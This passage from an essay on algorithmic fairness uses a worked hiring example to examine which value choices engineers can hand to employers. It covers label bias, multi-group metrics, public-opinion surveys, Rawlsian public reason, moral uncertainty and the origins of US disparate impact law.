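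Green accepts the formal approach when the gap between groups does not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision would not worsen one. An employer can judge as well as an engineer whether those conditions hold, or whether to pay for training. The employer can therefore make this choice, as long as somebody raises it before the engineers settle on a prediction problem.

Someone also has to judge whether the outcome is predictable enough to be worth predicting. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out, in which even the best scores were low. Governments may pass up more effective policies if researchers wrongly conclude from this that such outcomes are hard to predict, and may waste money and harm the people they meant to help if researchers wrongly conclude the opposite.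 Researchers can partly follow Jeffrey by publishing the accuracy figures and leaving governments to decide what is accurate enough, but they still have to judge whether the competition was a good test of how well anyone could predict these outcomes.

### Choosing what counts as success

A model learns to predict a target variable, a recorded outcome that stands in for what the designer cares about. So far the hiring example has assumed that the employer's records of good performance are accurate, but real records often aren't. Cooper and Abrams give the example of American lenders who turned down qualified black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. Engineers call this kind of error in the records label bias, and a model trained on those records would repeat the lenders' mistake.

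Suppose the employer's managers underrate the work of people from group B. According to their appraisals, 20% of group B's Low scorers would do the job well, but the true figure is 40%. The appraisals are right about everyone else. The employer still has 700 jobs to fill.

| | According to the appraisals | In fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate in group B (group A: 50%) | 32% | 48% |
| Good hires under the single cutoff | 560 | 560 |
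| Good hires under demographic parity | 470 | 500 |
| Cost of demographic parity in good hires | 90 | 60 |
| Capable applicants hired under the single cutoff (A, B) | 80%, 50% | 80%, 33% |
| Capable applicants hired under the engineers' equal opportunity rule (A, B) | 58%, 58% | 58%, 45% |

The appraisals produced a third of the apparent loss from demographic parity and most of the gap in base rates. The last row is more awkward for the engineers, because the rule they designed to satisfy equal opportunity does not satisfy it. A capable applicant from group B has a 45% chance of a job under that rule, compared with 58% for one from group A.

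More testing against the same kind of appraisal would not reveal the problem. If the employer hired 150 Low scorers from group B, 60 of them would do the job well, but managers would give good appraisals to only 30, so the score would still look calibrated and the rule would still look expensive.

Cooper and Abrams find this problem throughout research on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Researchers often acknowledge that the recorded outcomes are biased, then treat them as the truth when they measure accuracy. If a record is wrong, a prediction that differs from it may be correct, so some of the apparent loss in accuracy may come from correcting such errors. Researchers also commonly write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about the cost of accuracy, which leaves supporters of fairness to justify their position.

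Correcting unfair records does not always remove the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In the hiring example, 60 of the 90 lost good hires are still lost after the records are corrected, because High scorers from group A really are more likely to do the job well than Low scorers from group B. So Cooper and Abrams overstate the point when they say that measuring accuracy against unfair records makes the trade-off tautological, since it sets fairness against past unfairness.

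Whether managers underrate group B is a factual question that the employer could investigate by having people appraise work without knowing who did it. What counts as good work is a value choice. If one group tends to make more sales and the other tends to keep more customers, then choosing sales or customer loyalty as the target changes the base rates, and data can't show which one the employer ought to want.

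An employer can choose what the model predicts, but has to choose before the engineers train it. The employer can change a cutoff after training, but a model trained to predict sales cannot later estimate customer loyalty. The engineers could train a model for each, but only if the employer recorded both outcomes.

Some omissions are easier to repair. Green criticizes risk scores for defendants for leaving out the harm that detention does to them and their communities. A court could account for that harm by setting a higher cutoff for detention, without retraining the model. But it would have to estimate the harm separately, and someone who sees only a score labelled "risk" may not think to do so.

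The most difficult choice is how far to trust the records when the evidence of bias is incomplete. Correcting too little will harm capable applicants from group B, while correcting too much will lead the system to recommend people who do badly. Using the appraisals unchanged is also a choice, because it treats them as free of bias.

The engineer could follow Jeffrey and report a probability for each possibility. If figures of 20% and 40% for group B's Low scorers were equally likely, demographic parity would result in 75 fewer good hires on average. But the engineer cannot estimate from the appraisals how likely they are to be biased, and has to rely on other evidence or their own judgment for that probability.

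### Collecting data and training the model

A popular remedy for a model that predicts poorly for a disadvantaged group is to collect more information about its members. This can improve both accuracy and fairness by the usual measures. Cooper and Abrams object that it increases surveillance only for people who often face more of it already. The burden of disclosing information can also vary from person to person. Disclosing gender identity, for example, is riskier for a transgender applicant than for others, but some researchers who assign a burden to each piece of information assume it is the same for everyone.

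Cooper and Abrams suggest asking how much surveillance is tolerable in return for greater fairness, and treating the answer as a limit on the design. That would divide the work fairly cleanly, because engineers could report how well the model performs with and without each kind of information, and somebody else could set the limit.

Karaca worries about how different errors are weighed in training. Engineers can also leave this decision to an employer when a model produces accurate probabilities, because the employer can decide after training how much worse a bad hire is than a missed good one. But when no available model predicts well for everyone, engineers still face a value choice, because the training formula affects whose predictions are less accurate.

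Suppose group C makes up 5% of applicants. The first of two models is wrong about 10% of the other applicants and 30% of group C, for an average error rate of 11%. The second is wrong about 14% of the others and 15% of group C, for an average of about 14%. Engineers who minimise the average error will choose the first model, which does badly for group C. Bian and You list an alternative, minimax fairness, which minimises the highest error rate of any group and would favour the second model.

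Engineers could show the employer both models, but they could not show the employer every such choice, since a project may involve thousands of candidate models and many small decisions about missing data and unusual cases. They have to guess which choices would matter to the employer.

### Turning a definition into a number

Suppose the employer has chosen demographic parity and wants to know how far the system is from meeting it. With two groups, the obvious metric is the difference between their selection rates. With three groups, there is more than one way to combine the differences, and Bian and You set out four.

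Suppose three groups of equal size have selection rates of 50%, 30% and 55%. The employer could treat one group as the reference and compare each of the others with it. If the first group is the reference, the gaps are 20 and 5 points, which average 12.5. If the third group is the reference, they are 5 and 25 points, which average 15. The employer could instead average the gaps between all three pairs, which gives 16.7 points.

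| Formula | First group as reference | Third group as reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combine the other groups, then compare with the reference | 7.5 | 15 |
| Compare each other group with the reference, then average | 12.5 | 15 |
| Compare each group with everyone else, then average | 15 (no reference) | 15 (no reference) |
| Compare all pairs of groups, then average | 16.7 (no reference) | 16.7 (no reference) |

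If the employer's policy allowed a gap of up to 10 points, the formula would determine whether the system passed. It would pass only if the formula compared the first group with the other two combined, because the third group's high rate would then offset much of the second group's low rate.

Bian and You call the reference group the privileged group, so anyone who uses the first two formulas has to decide which group is privileged. They consider the objection that Asian Americans might count as the privileged group because they have a higher median income than white Americans. They reply that higher pay does not prove privilege. Foreign workers in Denmark, for instance, may earn more than Danes because a work permit requires a certain salary. Whether or not this reply succeeds, it depends on why the groups' incomes differ, not on mathematics.

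Comparing all pairs of groups avoids naming a privileged group, but it is also a value choice, because it counts a gap between two disadvantaged groups as heavily as an equal gap between either of them and the most advantaged group.

How to weigh group size is a similar question. Bian and You describe a measure called subgroup fairness, which multiplies the gap in a group's false positive rate by the share of the population made up of group members who would not succeed. A gap of 30 points with a share of 1% therefore counts the same as a gap of 3 points with a share of 10%. This weighting makes statistical sense because estimates for small groups are less reliable. But someone who thinks each person has a claim to fair treatment may not accept that a large gap matters less when it affects fewer people.

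An employer can easily choose between these formulas after seeing their results side by side, but an engineer can just as easily make that choice without realizing it, by using whichever formula a software package provides.

Individual fairness leaves more choices to the person who writes the formula, because treating similar applicants similarly requires a measure of similarity. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the principle does not specify which attributes are relevant or how to express attributes that are hard to quantify, such as addiction.

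Suppose two applicants have the same qualifications, but one spent three years out of work caring for a parent, and people with such gaps tend to get slightly lower appraisals. Engineers can estimate how much lower from data, but deciding whether the gap should count against the applicant requires a value judgment. A regulator could make that judgment, but could not rule on every comparison, since 2,000 applicants make almost two million pairs. The measure used to compare applicants therefore has to be a formula that combines many features of an application, and engineers will inevitably choose some of those features and how to scale them.

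### Reporting the results

Jeffrey's reply handles the final cutoff best, but engineers can undermine that reply by how they report the scores. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of the defence concerns the form in which advisers must communicate their results.

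Suppose again that a High score covers both applicants with a 90% chance of success and applicants with a 70% chance. An employer who thinks a bad hire costs three times what a good one brings in should hire only people whose chance is above 75%. The employer cannot do that if the engineers report only High or Low, because the engineers have already chosen a different cutoff. Reporting the percentages would solve most of the problem.

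### What engineers can hand over

A choice can depend on values without being arbitrary. Evidence can show that managers underrate group B, and an employer who wants loyal customers has good reason not to train a model on sales alone. Rudner proposed that scientists become precise about which value judgments they make, instead of making them haphazardly, and did not conclude that they should give up on objectivity.

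In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) argue that a formal model can bring out legitimate disagreements about what fairness means, and that designers should try to make the values in a model easy to understand and open to challenge. Mulligan and colleagues similarly hope that a clearer shared vocabulary will draw attention to value questions that designers would otherwise settle without anyone noticing.

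Engineers can also test how much a value choice matters. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, notes that machine-learning researchers routinely state their mathematical assumptions and check what happens when they relax them. They could do the same with assumptions about values, and with the contested facts those assumptions rest on.

Such a test in the hiring example shows that the single cutoff produces the most good hires whether or not the appraisals are accurate. If they are accurate, equal opportunity produces slightly more good hires than demographic parity. But if 40% of group B's Low scorers would do the job well, and the engineers recalculate the equal opportunity rule to reflect this, that rule produces about 483 good hires, compared with 500 under demographic parity. An employer can therefore rely on the finding that both fairness rules reduce the number of good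 hires, but should investigate the appraisals before using that number to choose between them.

The value choices that can be separated cleanly from the technical work are those an employer can change without changing the model. If the model's probabilities are reliable, these include the cutoff, the relative weight of different errors, and the choice between fairness definitions such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. They also include the formula for comparing several groups, once someone recognizes that there is a choice of formula.

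Engineers can only partly separate the technical work from the choice of problem, target variable, data collection limits and similarity measure. An employer or regulator can decide what the system should aim for, but must do so before seeing the results and depends on engineers to explain which versions they could build. Engineers will still decide much of the detail.

Engineers cannot leave it to others to judge whether something is good enough to rely on or important enough to mention. They have to decide whether the appraisals are sound enough to train on and when to stop looking for errors in them. Jeffrey's reply does not help much, because working out a probability for every assumption would require further assumptions. Reporting the assumptions also requires judgment. Cooper quotes the economist Edward Leamer, who wrote that a researcher has to decide which assumptions "are worth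 reporting". An outside auditor could question the engineers' selection, but would also have to choose which assumptions to include.

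## How do people disagree about fair algorithms, and should that change the choice?

If the employer cannot use facts and mathematics to decide which row of the hiring table to pick, they might turn to public opinion. Researchers have surveyed people's views of fair algorithms for several years, mostly in the United States, and have found more agreement than the political debate would suggest, though the agreement is narrower than it seems.

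### Where people agree and where they split

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 US residents. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that recommends which job applicants to interview. In the other, 595 people read about an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release on bail. Each participant read one of four descriptions:

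- The neutral algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their demographic group.
- The affirmative algorithm was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups than similar people from other groups.
- The discriminatory algorithm favoured historically privileged groups in the same way.
- The control description did not mention groups.

Lima and colleagues call the first algorithm "fair", but "neutral" is a safer name because people disagree about whether neutrality is fair. Participants rated how fair and objective their algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

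In both experiments, people rated the neutral algorithm above the affirmative and discriminatory ones on all four measures. Liberals and conservatives did not differ detectably in their views of the neutral algorithm. People across the political spectrum rated the discriminatory algorithm poorly, though liberals rated it lower than conservatives did.

In the hiring experiment, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm. In the bail experiment, political leaning made no significant difference, but race did. Participants who were not white rated the affirmative algorithm higher than white participants did on all four measures. Race made no significant difference in hiring, and gender made none in either experiment.

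Lima and colleagues conclude that conservatives considered the affirmative hiring algorithm as unfair as the discriminatory one, while liberals viewed it as favourably as the neutral one. This slightly overstates their results, because the trend they report for the affirmative algorithm is in trust and support, not in its perceived fairness.

These divisions were also small compared with the effect of the algorithm itself. The researchers measured both with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what other factors explain. The type of algorithm explained 14% to 19% of the variation in hiring and 16% to 24% in bail. Differences in its effect by politics (in hiring) or race (in bail) explained only 2% or 3%.

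People may split partly because they disagree about who is marginalised. The descriptions named no groups, so the researchers asked participants which ones came to mind. About 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% mentioned women or men, 16% mentioned people on low incomes and 13% mentioned LGBTQ+ people. In the hiring experiment, liberals were more likely to mention each of these groups. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely to mention racial minorities. These differences are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because people may answer an open question with only the groups they think of first. Someone who wrote only "black Americans" may still believe that women face discrimination.

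If people disagree because some know less about past injustice, telling them about it should reduce the disagreement. To test this, the experiments had some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination and then judge how fair hiring or bail decisions were. Others made that judgement without reading the paragraphs, and the rest did neither. These differences did not significantly change how people rated any of the algorithms. In the hiring experiment, the researchers recruited the people who read the paragraphs a week after the others, which weakens the comparison. But they recruited everyone at the same time for the bail experiment and found no effect there either. Two impersonal paragraphs are a weak test of persuasion, and the researchers suggest that accounts of personal experience might have a larger effect.

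*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) matches fairness definitions to political positions. It associates the right with ignoring the protected attribute and the left with affirmative action that brings groups' decision rates closer together. The experiments support only part of this. Liberals were more willing to favour marginalised groups, at least in hiring, but they liked the neutral algorithm as much as conservatives did.

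### Politics, deservingness and the reasons for a gap

People also disagree about what information an algorithm should use. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 US respondents how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant in bail decisions. On a 7-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.24 for each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point in all. The gap was widest for juvenile misdemeanours, at about 1.6 points.

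Yet people of all political leanings ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order. They considered the current charge and adult criminal record the fairest to use, followed by juvenile record, with age, gender and race at the bottom. An engineer could use this shared ranking to decide which fact to drop first, but not how many to drop.

Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom*, studied choices between people instead of ratings. They showed 747 US respondents pairs of imaginary people with randomly assigned characteristics and asked who should receive a service, or who should lose it. The services were housing, a tuition grant, a life-saving COVID treatment and relief from mild COVID symptoms. Democrats were almost 10% more likely to choose someone who grew up poor than someone who grew up upper class, whereas Republicans showed no significant preference. Democrats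 also favoured fellow Democrats by almost 10%, and Republicans favoured fellow Republicans by about 5%.

Respondents from both parties mostly ignored race when the description stated it, but consistently held a criminal record against people. Because of racial inequality in American criminal justice, a system that copied these choices could disadvantage black people even if it ignored their race. Hannan and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that public views of fairness will fix unfair models.

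Their respondents' preferences also varied with the service. They favoured older people for housing and pain relief but younger people for tuition and life-saving treatment. Earlier studies that Lima and colleagues review found that the fairness definition people preferred also depended on the decision. People preferred equal false positive rates for bail, but equal true and false positive rates for predictions of child maltreatment.

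A preference that people express in one setting can work badly in another. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare*, asked people how to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Their first study had 200 participants, and their second had 1,800 and also stated the applicants' race. Participants generally thought it fairest to divide the money in proportion to the repayment rates, rather than split it equally or give it all to the applicant with the higher rate. The researchers call this "calibrated fairness", which is not the same as calibration.

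An employer cannot give someone part of a job, but could run a lottery in which chances are proportional to scores. In the hiring example, High scorers would have a 68% chance and Low scorers 17%. About 427 of the 700 hires would do the job well, compared with 470 under demographic parity and 560 under the single cutoff. The most popular rule for loans would therefore lead to fewer good hires than any rule in the hiring table. Capable applicants would still have unequal chances, 58% in group A and 43% in group B.

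Race affected people's judgments in the second loan study, even though all the fairness definitions it tested treat race as irrelevant. When one applicant's repayment rate was much higher, people thought it fairer to give that applicant all the money than to split it equally, but only if the stronger applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

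People may also care about why groups differ. Infra-marginality refers to gaps in error rates that arise because the groups themselves differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* by asking 85 people, most with some knowledge of machine learning, about a system for detecting cancer in patients of two races.

Participants first learned how accurate a separate model for each race would be, then rated three versions of a combined system. If the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, for example, the combined system could be 88% accurate for both races, 83% accurate for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. People preferred equal accuracy in the combined system when the separate models were equally accurate, but when the separate models differed in accuracy, they gave the highest average rating to the version that kept the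 difference.

Tong and colleagues take this to mean that people accept differences they consider legitimate. In support of that reading, the preference for keeping the difference was no longer statistically significant when the race with the more accurate model also had more training data, perhaps because people blamed the difference on the data. But the version with 88% accuracy for both races is better for one race and worse for neither, so it is hard to see why anyone would think it less fair. The unequal version's lead over this one also mostly fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers themselves suggest that participants may have anchored on the accuracies they saw first. The study varied accuracy, not base rates, so it does not show how people would judge the 50% and 32% in the hiring example.

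### What the surveys cannot show

Four of these five studies recruited Americans through online work platforms, whose users tend to be younger and more liberal than the population. In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 51% of respondents were liberals or Democrats, compared with 33% of the public. Few were very conservative, so the estimate of the partisan gap is least reliable at that end. The fifth study recruited largely from university mailing lists and data science groups. Engineers cannot use any of these samples to estimate what share of a country supports a definition, or to draw conclusions about countries with different political divisions.

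The participants also had nothing at stake. Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, point out that people's stated preferences often differ from their actual ones. They also cite evidence that the same person may switch between favouring equal opportunities and equal outcomes. They proposed an experiment in which 1,000 online workers would transcribe handwriting and then vote on how to divide bonuses. The vote would determine real payments for half of the workers and be hypothetical for the other half. Comparing the two groups would show how well a survey predicts what people choose when the result affects them.

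The scenarios also omit trade-offs. Participants in the hiring experiment learned which groups an algorithm favoured, but not how many good hires the employer would lose by using it. Supporters of the affirmative algorithm might change their minds on learning that the employer would lose 90 good hires out of 560, and opponents might change theirs if the loss were five.

The biggest difficulty is working out what people mean by neutrality. Lima and colleagues say their neutral algorithm gives similar individuals the same chance, but in the hiring example this could describe two different rules.

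If "similar" means having the same score, the single cutoff is neutral, because it hires every High scorer and no Low scorer. Equal opportunity then looks affirmative, because a High scorer is certain of a job in group B but has only a 73% chance in group A. If "similar" means being equally capable, equal opportunity is neutral and the single cutoff favours group A.

A liberal and a conservative could therefore both support the neutral algorithm and then choose different rows of the hiring table. Mulligan and colleagues found a similar confusion in the COMPAS dispute. Neutrality has broad support, but the employer cannot use that support to decide which rule to adopt.

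### Disagreements about facts and about values

Two people who choose different rows may have the same values but different beliefs about the world. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates values from beliefs by distinguishing what a decision-maker cares about (the construct space) from what the records contain (the observed space). In hiring, the construct is whether someone would do the job well, and the observations include applications and appraisals. Nobody can observe the construct directly, so a designer has to assume something about how the two are related.

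Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about recorded data, which they call worldviews. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the records are essentially accurate, so a recorded difference between groups is real. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in what matters for the decision, so a recorded difference reflects bias in how people made the records.

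They show that each worldview supports a different kind of rule. If the records are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly also treats people with similar abilities similarly. If the groups are equal, giving them similar results avoids discrimination. But if the groups differ, forcing equal results disadvantages members of the group that does better at the task.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect the worldviews to specific fairness definitions. They say a model amplifies disparity if the gap between groups is larger in its decisions than in the construct. An employer who avoids this would never have a larger gap between groups in selection rates than in the share of applicants who are capable.

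If the groups are equally capable, no gap is acceptable, so the employer needs demographic parity. If the records are accurate, equalized odds is enough. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, and equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

Under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates can't exceed the gap in base rates, because TPR and FPR both lie between 0 and 1. In the hiring example, with 700 jobs to fill, equalized odds means hiring about 57% of capable applicants and 20% of incapable ones. The gap in selection rates is then about 0.38 times the 18-point gap in base rates, or 7 percentage points.

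Predictive parity does not prevent the gap in selection rates from exceeding the gap in base rates. The single cutoff satisfies predictive parity, but its selection rates differ by 30 points when base rates differ by only 18. The table below applies this test to the rules in the hiring example. The middle row uses the case where managers underrate group B's Low scorers, 40% of whom would do the job well.

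| Belief about the applicants | Capable (A, B) | Largest acceptable gap | Single cutoff (30-point gap) | Equal opportunity (3-point gap) | Demographic parity (no gap) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The records are accurate | 50%, 32% | 18 points | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The records underrate group B | 50%, 48% | 2 points | Fails | Fails narrowly | Passes |
| The groups are equally capable | 50%, 50% | None | Fails | Fails | Passes |

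People who agree on the test can therefore still disagree about equal opportunity if they disagree about the appraisals. Their disagreement about the appraisals is factual, and the employer could reduce it by investigating them. Yeom and Tschantz consider both of the original worldviews unlikely to be true in practice, and they add a range of intermediate worldviews, like the one in the middle row of the table, that depend on how biased the records are.

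The test itself depends on a value judgement that no study of the appraisals would settle. A supporter of the single cutoff might accept every figure in the first row and still see nothing wrong with a 30-point gap, because everyone the employer hired was a better prospect than everyone it rejected.

The second worldview also has two meanings. Friedler and colleagues note that someone may accept that groups differ but want decisions to treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools. Both versions lead to the same mathematics, but only one is a belief about the applicants' abilities. Suppose two people support demographic parity, one because they think the appraisals are biased and the other because they think group B had worse schools. If an investigation showed the appraisals were accurate, the first would have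 a reason to change their mind and the second would not.

Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer to explain why people disagree about fair algorithms. Most people think society should level the playing field up to some point in life and hold individuals responsible for their choices and effort after that. They disagree about when that point comes. Someone who thinks it comes before people apply for jobs will want to judge applicants as they are now, while someone who thinks hiring should still help level the field will not.

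*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that these assumptions matter more than whether a definition compares individuals or groups. Someone who believes that group B's scores understate its members' ability could apply that belief to groups, by asking for more equal selection rates, or to individuals, by asking the employer to treat a Low scorer from group B as similar to a somewhat higher scorer from group A.

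Surveys rarely separate the two kinds of disagreement. When information about past discrimination did not change people's ratings, they may have disbelieved it, known it already, or accepted it without thinking that it justified favouring anyone. A more useful survey would ask people which rule they would choose if the appraisals were accurate, and which if they were biased. Anyone who chose the same rule in both cases would be disagreeing with others about something other than the accuracy of the appraisals.

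### Ignoring the split

Suppose the employer has investigated the appraisals and people still disagree. One answer is that the disagreement should not change the employer's choice, since popularity does not make a definition right. Majorities have supported keeping women and racial minorities out of many jobs, and they were wrong. Some survey respondents also had preferences that deserve no weight in hiring, such as giving more to members of their own party.

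Polarisation can also grow without any new arguments. If a party adopts a fairness definition as a slogan, support for that definition may rise among the party's voters and fall among its opponents. An employer who changed the rule each time this happened would be responding to party campaigns.

But disagreement can be a sign of error. If many informed people think carefully about a question and reach a different conclusion from the employer's, the employer should be less confident, especially if they reached it independently. A thousand people who adopt the same politician's view provide little more evidence than the politician does.

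A more serious objection concerns legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds others. Even if the employer is correct that equal opportunity is the fairest rule, that alone doesn't entitle it to impose the rule on 2,000 applicants who disagree. This objection is much stronger against a government agency, whose decisions people often can't avoid, than against one firm among many.

### Looking for reasons that everyone could accept

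In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that citizens who disagree should justify their use of political power on fundamental questions with reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept. He called this public reason. Under this principle, a government may ban a practice because it harms people, but not because one religion forbids it.

Reuben Binns applied this idea to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). Binns argued that people and institutions that use algorithms should be able to justify both their evidence and their values in terms that the people subject to the decisions could reasonably accept. Iason Gabriel made a related argument about AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel thought the aim should be to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs,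 not to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines.

This approach has an advantage over counting opinions because it tests reasons. It rules out favouring a group just because it has always been privileged, which participants of all political leanings also rejected. It also requires the employer to give rejected applicants an explanation they could engage with, such as "we hired the people most likely to do the job well".

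But it does not single out one row of the hiring table. Supporters of the single cutoff can say that people with equal scores should have equal chances, and supporters of equal opportunity can say the same about equally capable people. A reasonable person could accept either reason. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, considers whether people could at least agree on minimum standards for any algorithm. That does not work either, because it is mathematically impossible to meet even the simple standards that most people find intuitive all at once.

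Gabriel also discusses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Suppose you know that you are one of the 820 capable applicants but not which group you belong to. Your overall chance of a job is 68% under the single cutoff, 58% under equal opportunity and 57% under demographic parity. If you want the best overall chance, you would choose the single cutoff. If you want to protect yourself against being in the worse-off group, you would choose equal opportunity, which gives you a 58% chance in either group, whereas the single cutoff gives you only 50% in group B. So even people who can't favor their own group may disagree, depending on how cautious they are.

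*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper, raises two further problems with borrowing from Rawls. His theory of justice was about whole societies, so it leaves open what is fair in a particular local decision. It also describes an idealised society, and applying it to a real one takes a lot of interpretation. Public reason has similar limits, since Rawls meant it for constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and it isn't obvious that a private firm's hiring rule is either.

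Critics also worry that seeking agreement favours the status quo. If the employer keeps the single cutoff until everyone can accept a replacement, anyone who benefits from it can block change by refusing to agree. Green makes a related argument that formal definitions of fairness lead to reforms that uphold social hierarchies. A defender of public reason can reply that existing rules need justification too. A capable applicant from group B has an obvious objection to the single cutoff, and the employer cannot answer it by saying that the cutoff came first. The defender's reply works only if the employer compares all the rules without treating any of them as the default.

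### Hedging between moral views

An employer who is unsure which moral view is right could give some weight to each. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In the simplest version, the employer estimates how likely each view is to be correct, rates each option under each view, and chooses the option with the highest average rating, weighted by those likelihoods.

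Suppose one view cares only about the number of good hires, and another cares only about the gap between the groups in capable applicants' chances. Give each view's favourite rule a score of 1 and its least favourite a score of 0:

| | Single cutoff | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View that counts good hires | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| View that compares capable applicants' chances | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |

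If q is the probability that the second view is correct, the single cutoff scores 1 − q on average, and equal opportunity scores 0.1(1 − q) + q. Equal opportunity scores higher when q is above about 47%, so it can be the better choice even if the employer thinks the second view, that equality matters more, is slightly less likely than not to be correct.

This approach takes both views seriously, and it lets a small chance of a grave wrong outweigh a large chance of a minor one. But the answer depends on how one compares the two views. Suppose the employer adds a fourth option, a lottery among all 2,000 applicants. It would produce only 287 good hires, so on the first view the lottery now scores lowest, and the score for equal opportunity rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Equal opportunity then beats the single cutoff whenever q is above about 23%. Including the lottery halves the threshold, even though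 nobody would choose it. Other ways of setting the scale avoid this problem, but choosing among them is another value choice.

Hedging also doesn't necessarily lead to a compromise. In this example, the score changes at a constant rate as the employer moves jobs from group A to group B, so the best rule is almost always one of the extremes. An employer who wants a compromise could stop halfway between the single cutoff and equal opportunity. The employer would then hire about 432 people from group A and 268 from group B, and about 520 of those 700 would do the job well. Capable applicants would have a 69% chance of being hired in group A and a 54% chance in group B. Each side would get part of what it wanted, but both could still call the result unfair.

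Most importantly, polarisation is different from uncertainty. A society may be split evenly between people who are all completely certain, and the fact that half of them hold a view does not make it 50% likely to be right. Hedging suits an employer who is personally undecided, and it suits factual questions even better. An employer who is unsure whether the appraisals are biased can hedge more easily because both possibilities can be compared in the same unit, the number of good hires.

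### Agreeing on how to decide

People who cannot agree on a rule may still agree on a fair way to choose one. For example, people accept election results they dislike partly because they accept voting as a way to decide. A procedure they accept can therefore give a decision legitimacy that the employer's own reasoning cannot, without requiring anyone to give up their moral view.

But the design of a procedure affects its result. Suppose the applicants knew their scores and voted for whichever rule gave them the best chance of a job. The 500 High scorers from group A would vote for the single cutoff, which guarantees them a job. The 800 Low scorers from group B would vote for demographic parity, which gives them a 19% chance, compared with 17% under equal opportunity and none under the single cutoff. The other 700 applicants would have no reason to vote, because group B's High scorers get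 a job under all three rules and group A's Low scorers never do. Demographic parity would win by 800 votes to 500, even though nobody voted based on fairness. If the employer's customers voted instead, a different rule might win.

An expert panel faces the same problem. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair than others did. They recommend that oversight bodies include people with different political views and people with direct experience of the decisions. People with direct experience can be hard to find. Only 15% of the respondents had attended a bail hearing, even though the researchers specifically tried to recruit people with experience of crime and the courts.

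A procedure also needs limits, or a majority could vote to disadvantage a minority. Those limits are value choices too, so people will also disagree about them. This disagreement may be easier to handle, because people choosing a general procedure often do not know which side it will favour in later cases. But someone who thinks a rule violates a basic right has no reason to accept it just because it won a vote.

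Polarisation strengthens the case for this answer more than for the other three. The more deeply people disagree, the less an employer can expect them to accept its judgement about fairness, and the more it matters who made the decision and how. It doesn't follow that the right rule lies halfway between the two camps, or that the employer should stop checking the appraisals while the dispute continues. In many countries, anti-discrimination law already provides a procedure and some limits, although political parties also fight over that law.

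## What happens when the law behind a definition becomes a partisan issue?

Engineers who do not want to base a fairness test on their own opinions often borrow one from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and courts recognise two ways of breaking it. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for example by refusing to interview women. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

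The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers to have finished high school or to pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers more often than white workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

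### From a court ruling to software

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies chose the four-fifths rule to decide which gaps in selection rates deserved attention. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

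California's regulators were the first to use the 80% figure, which didn't come from a theory of fairness. Dan Biddle recounts in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* that some members of their advisory panel wanted 70% and others wanted 90%, so the panel compromised on 80%.

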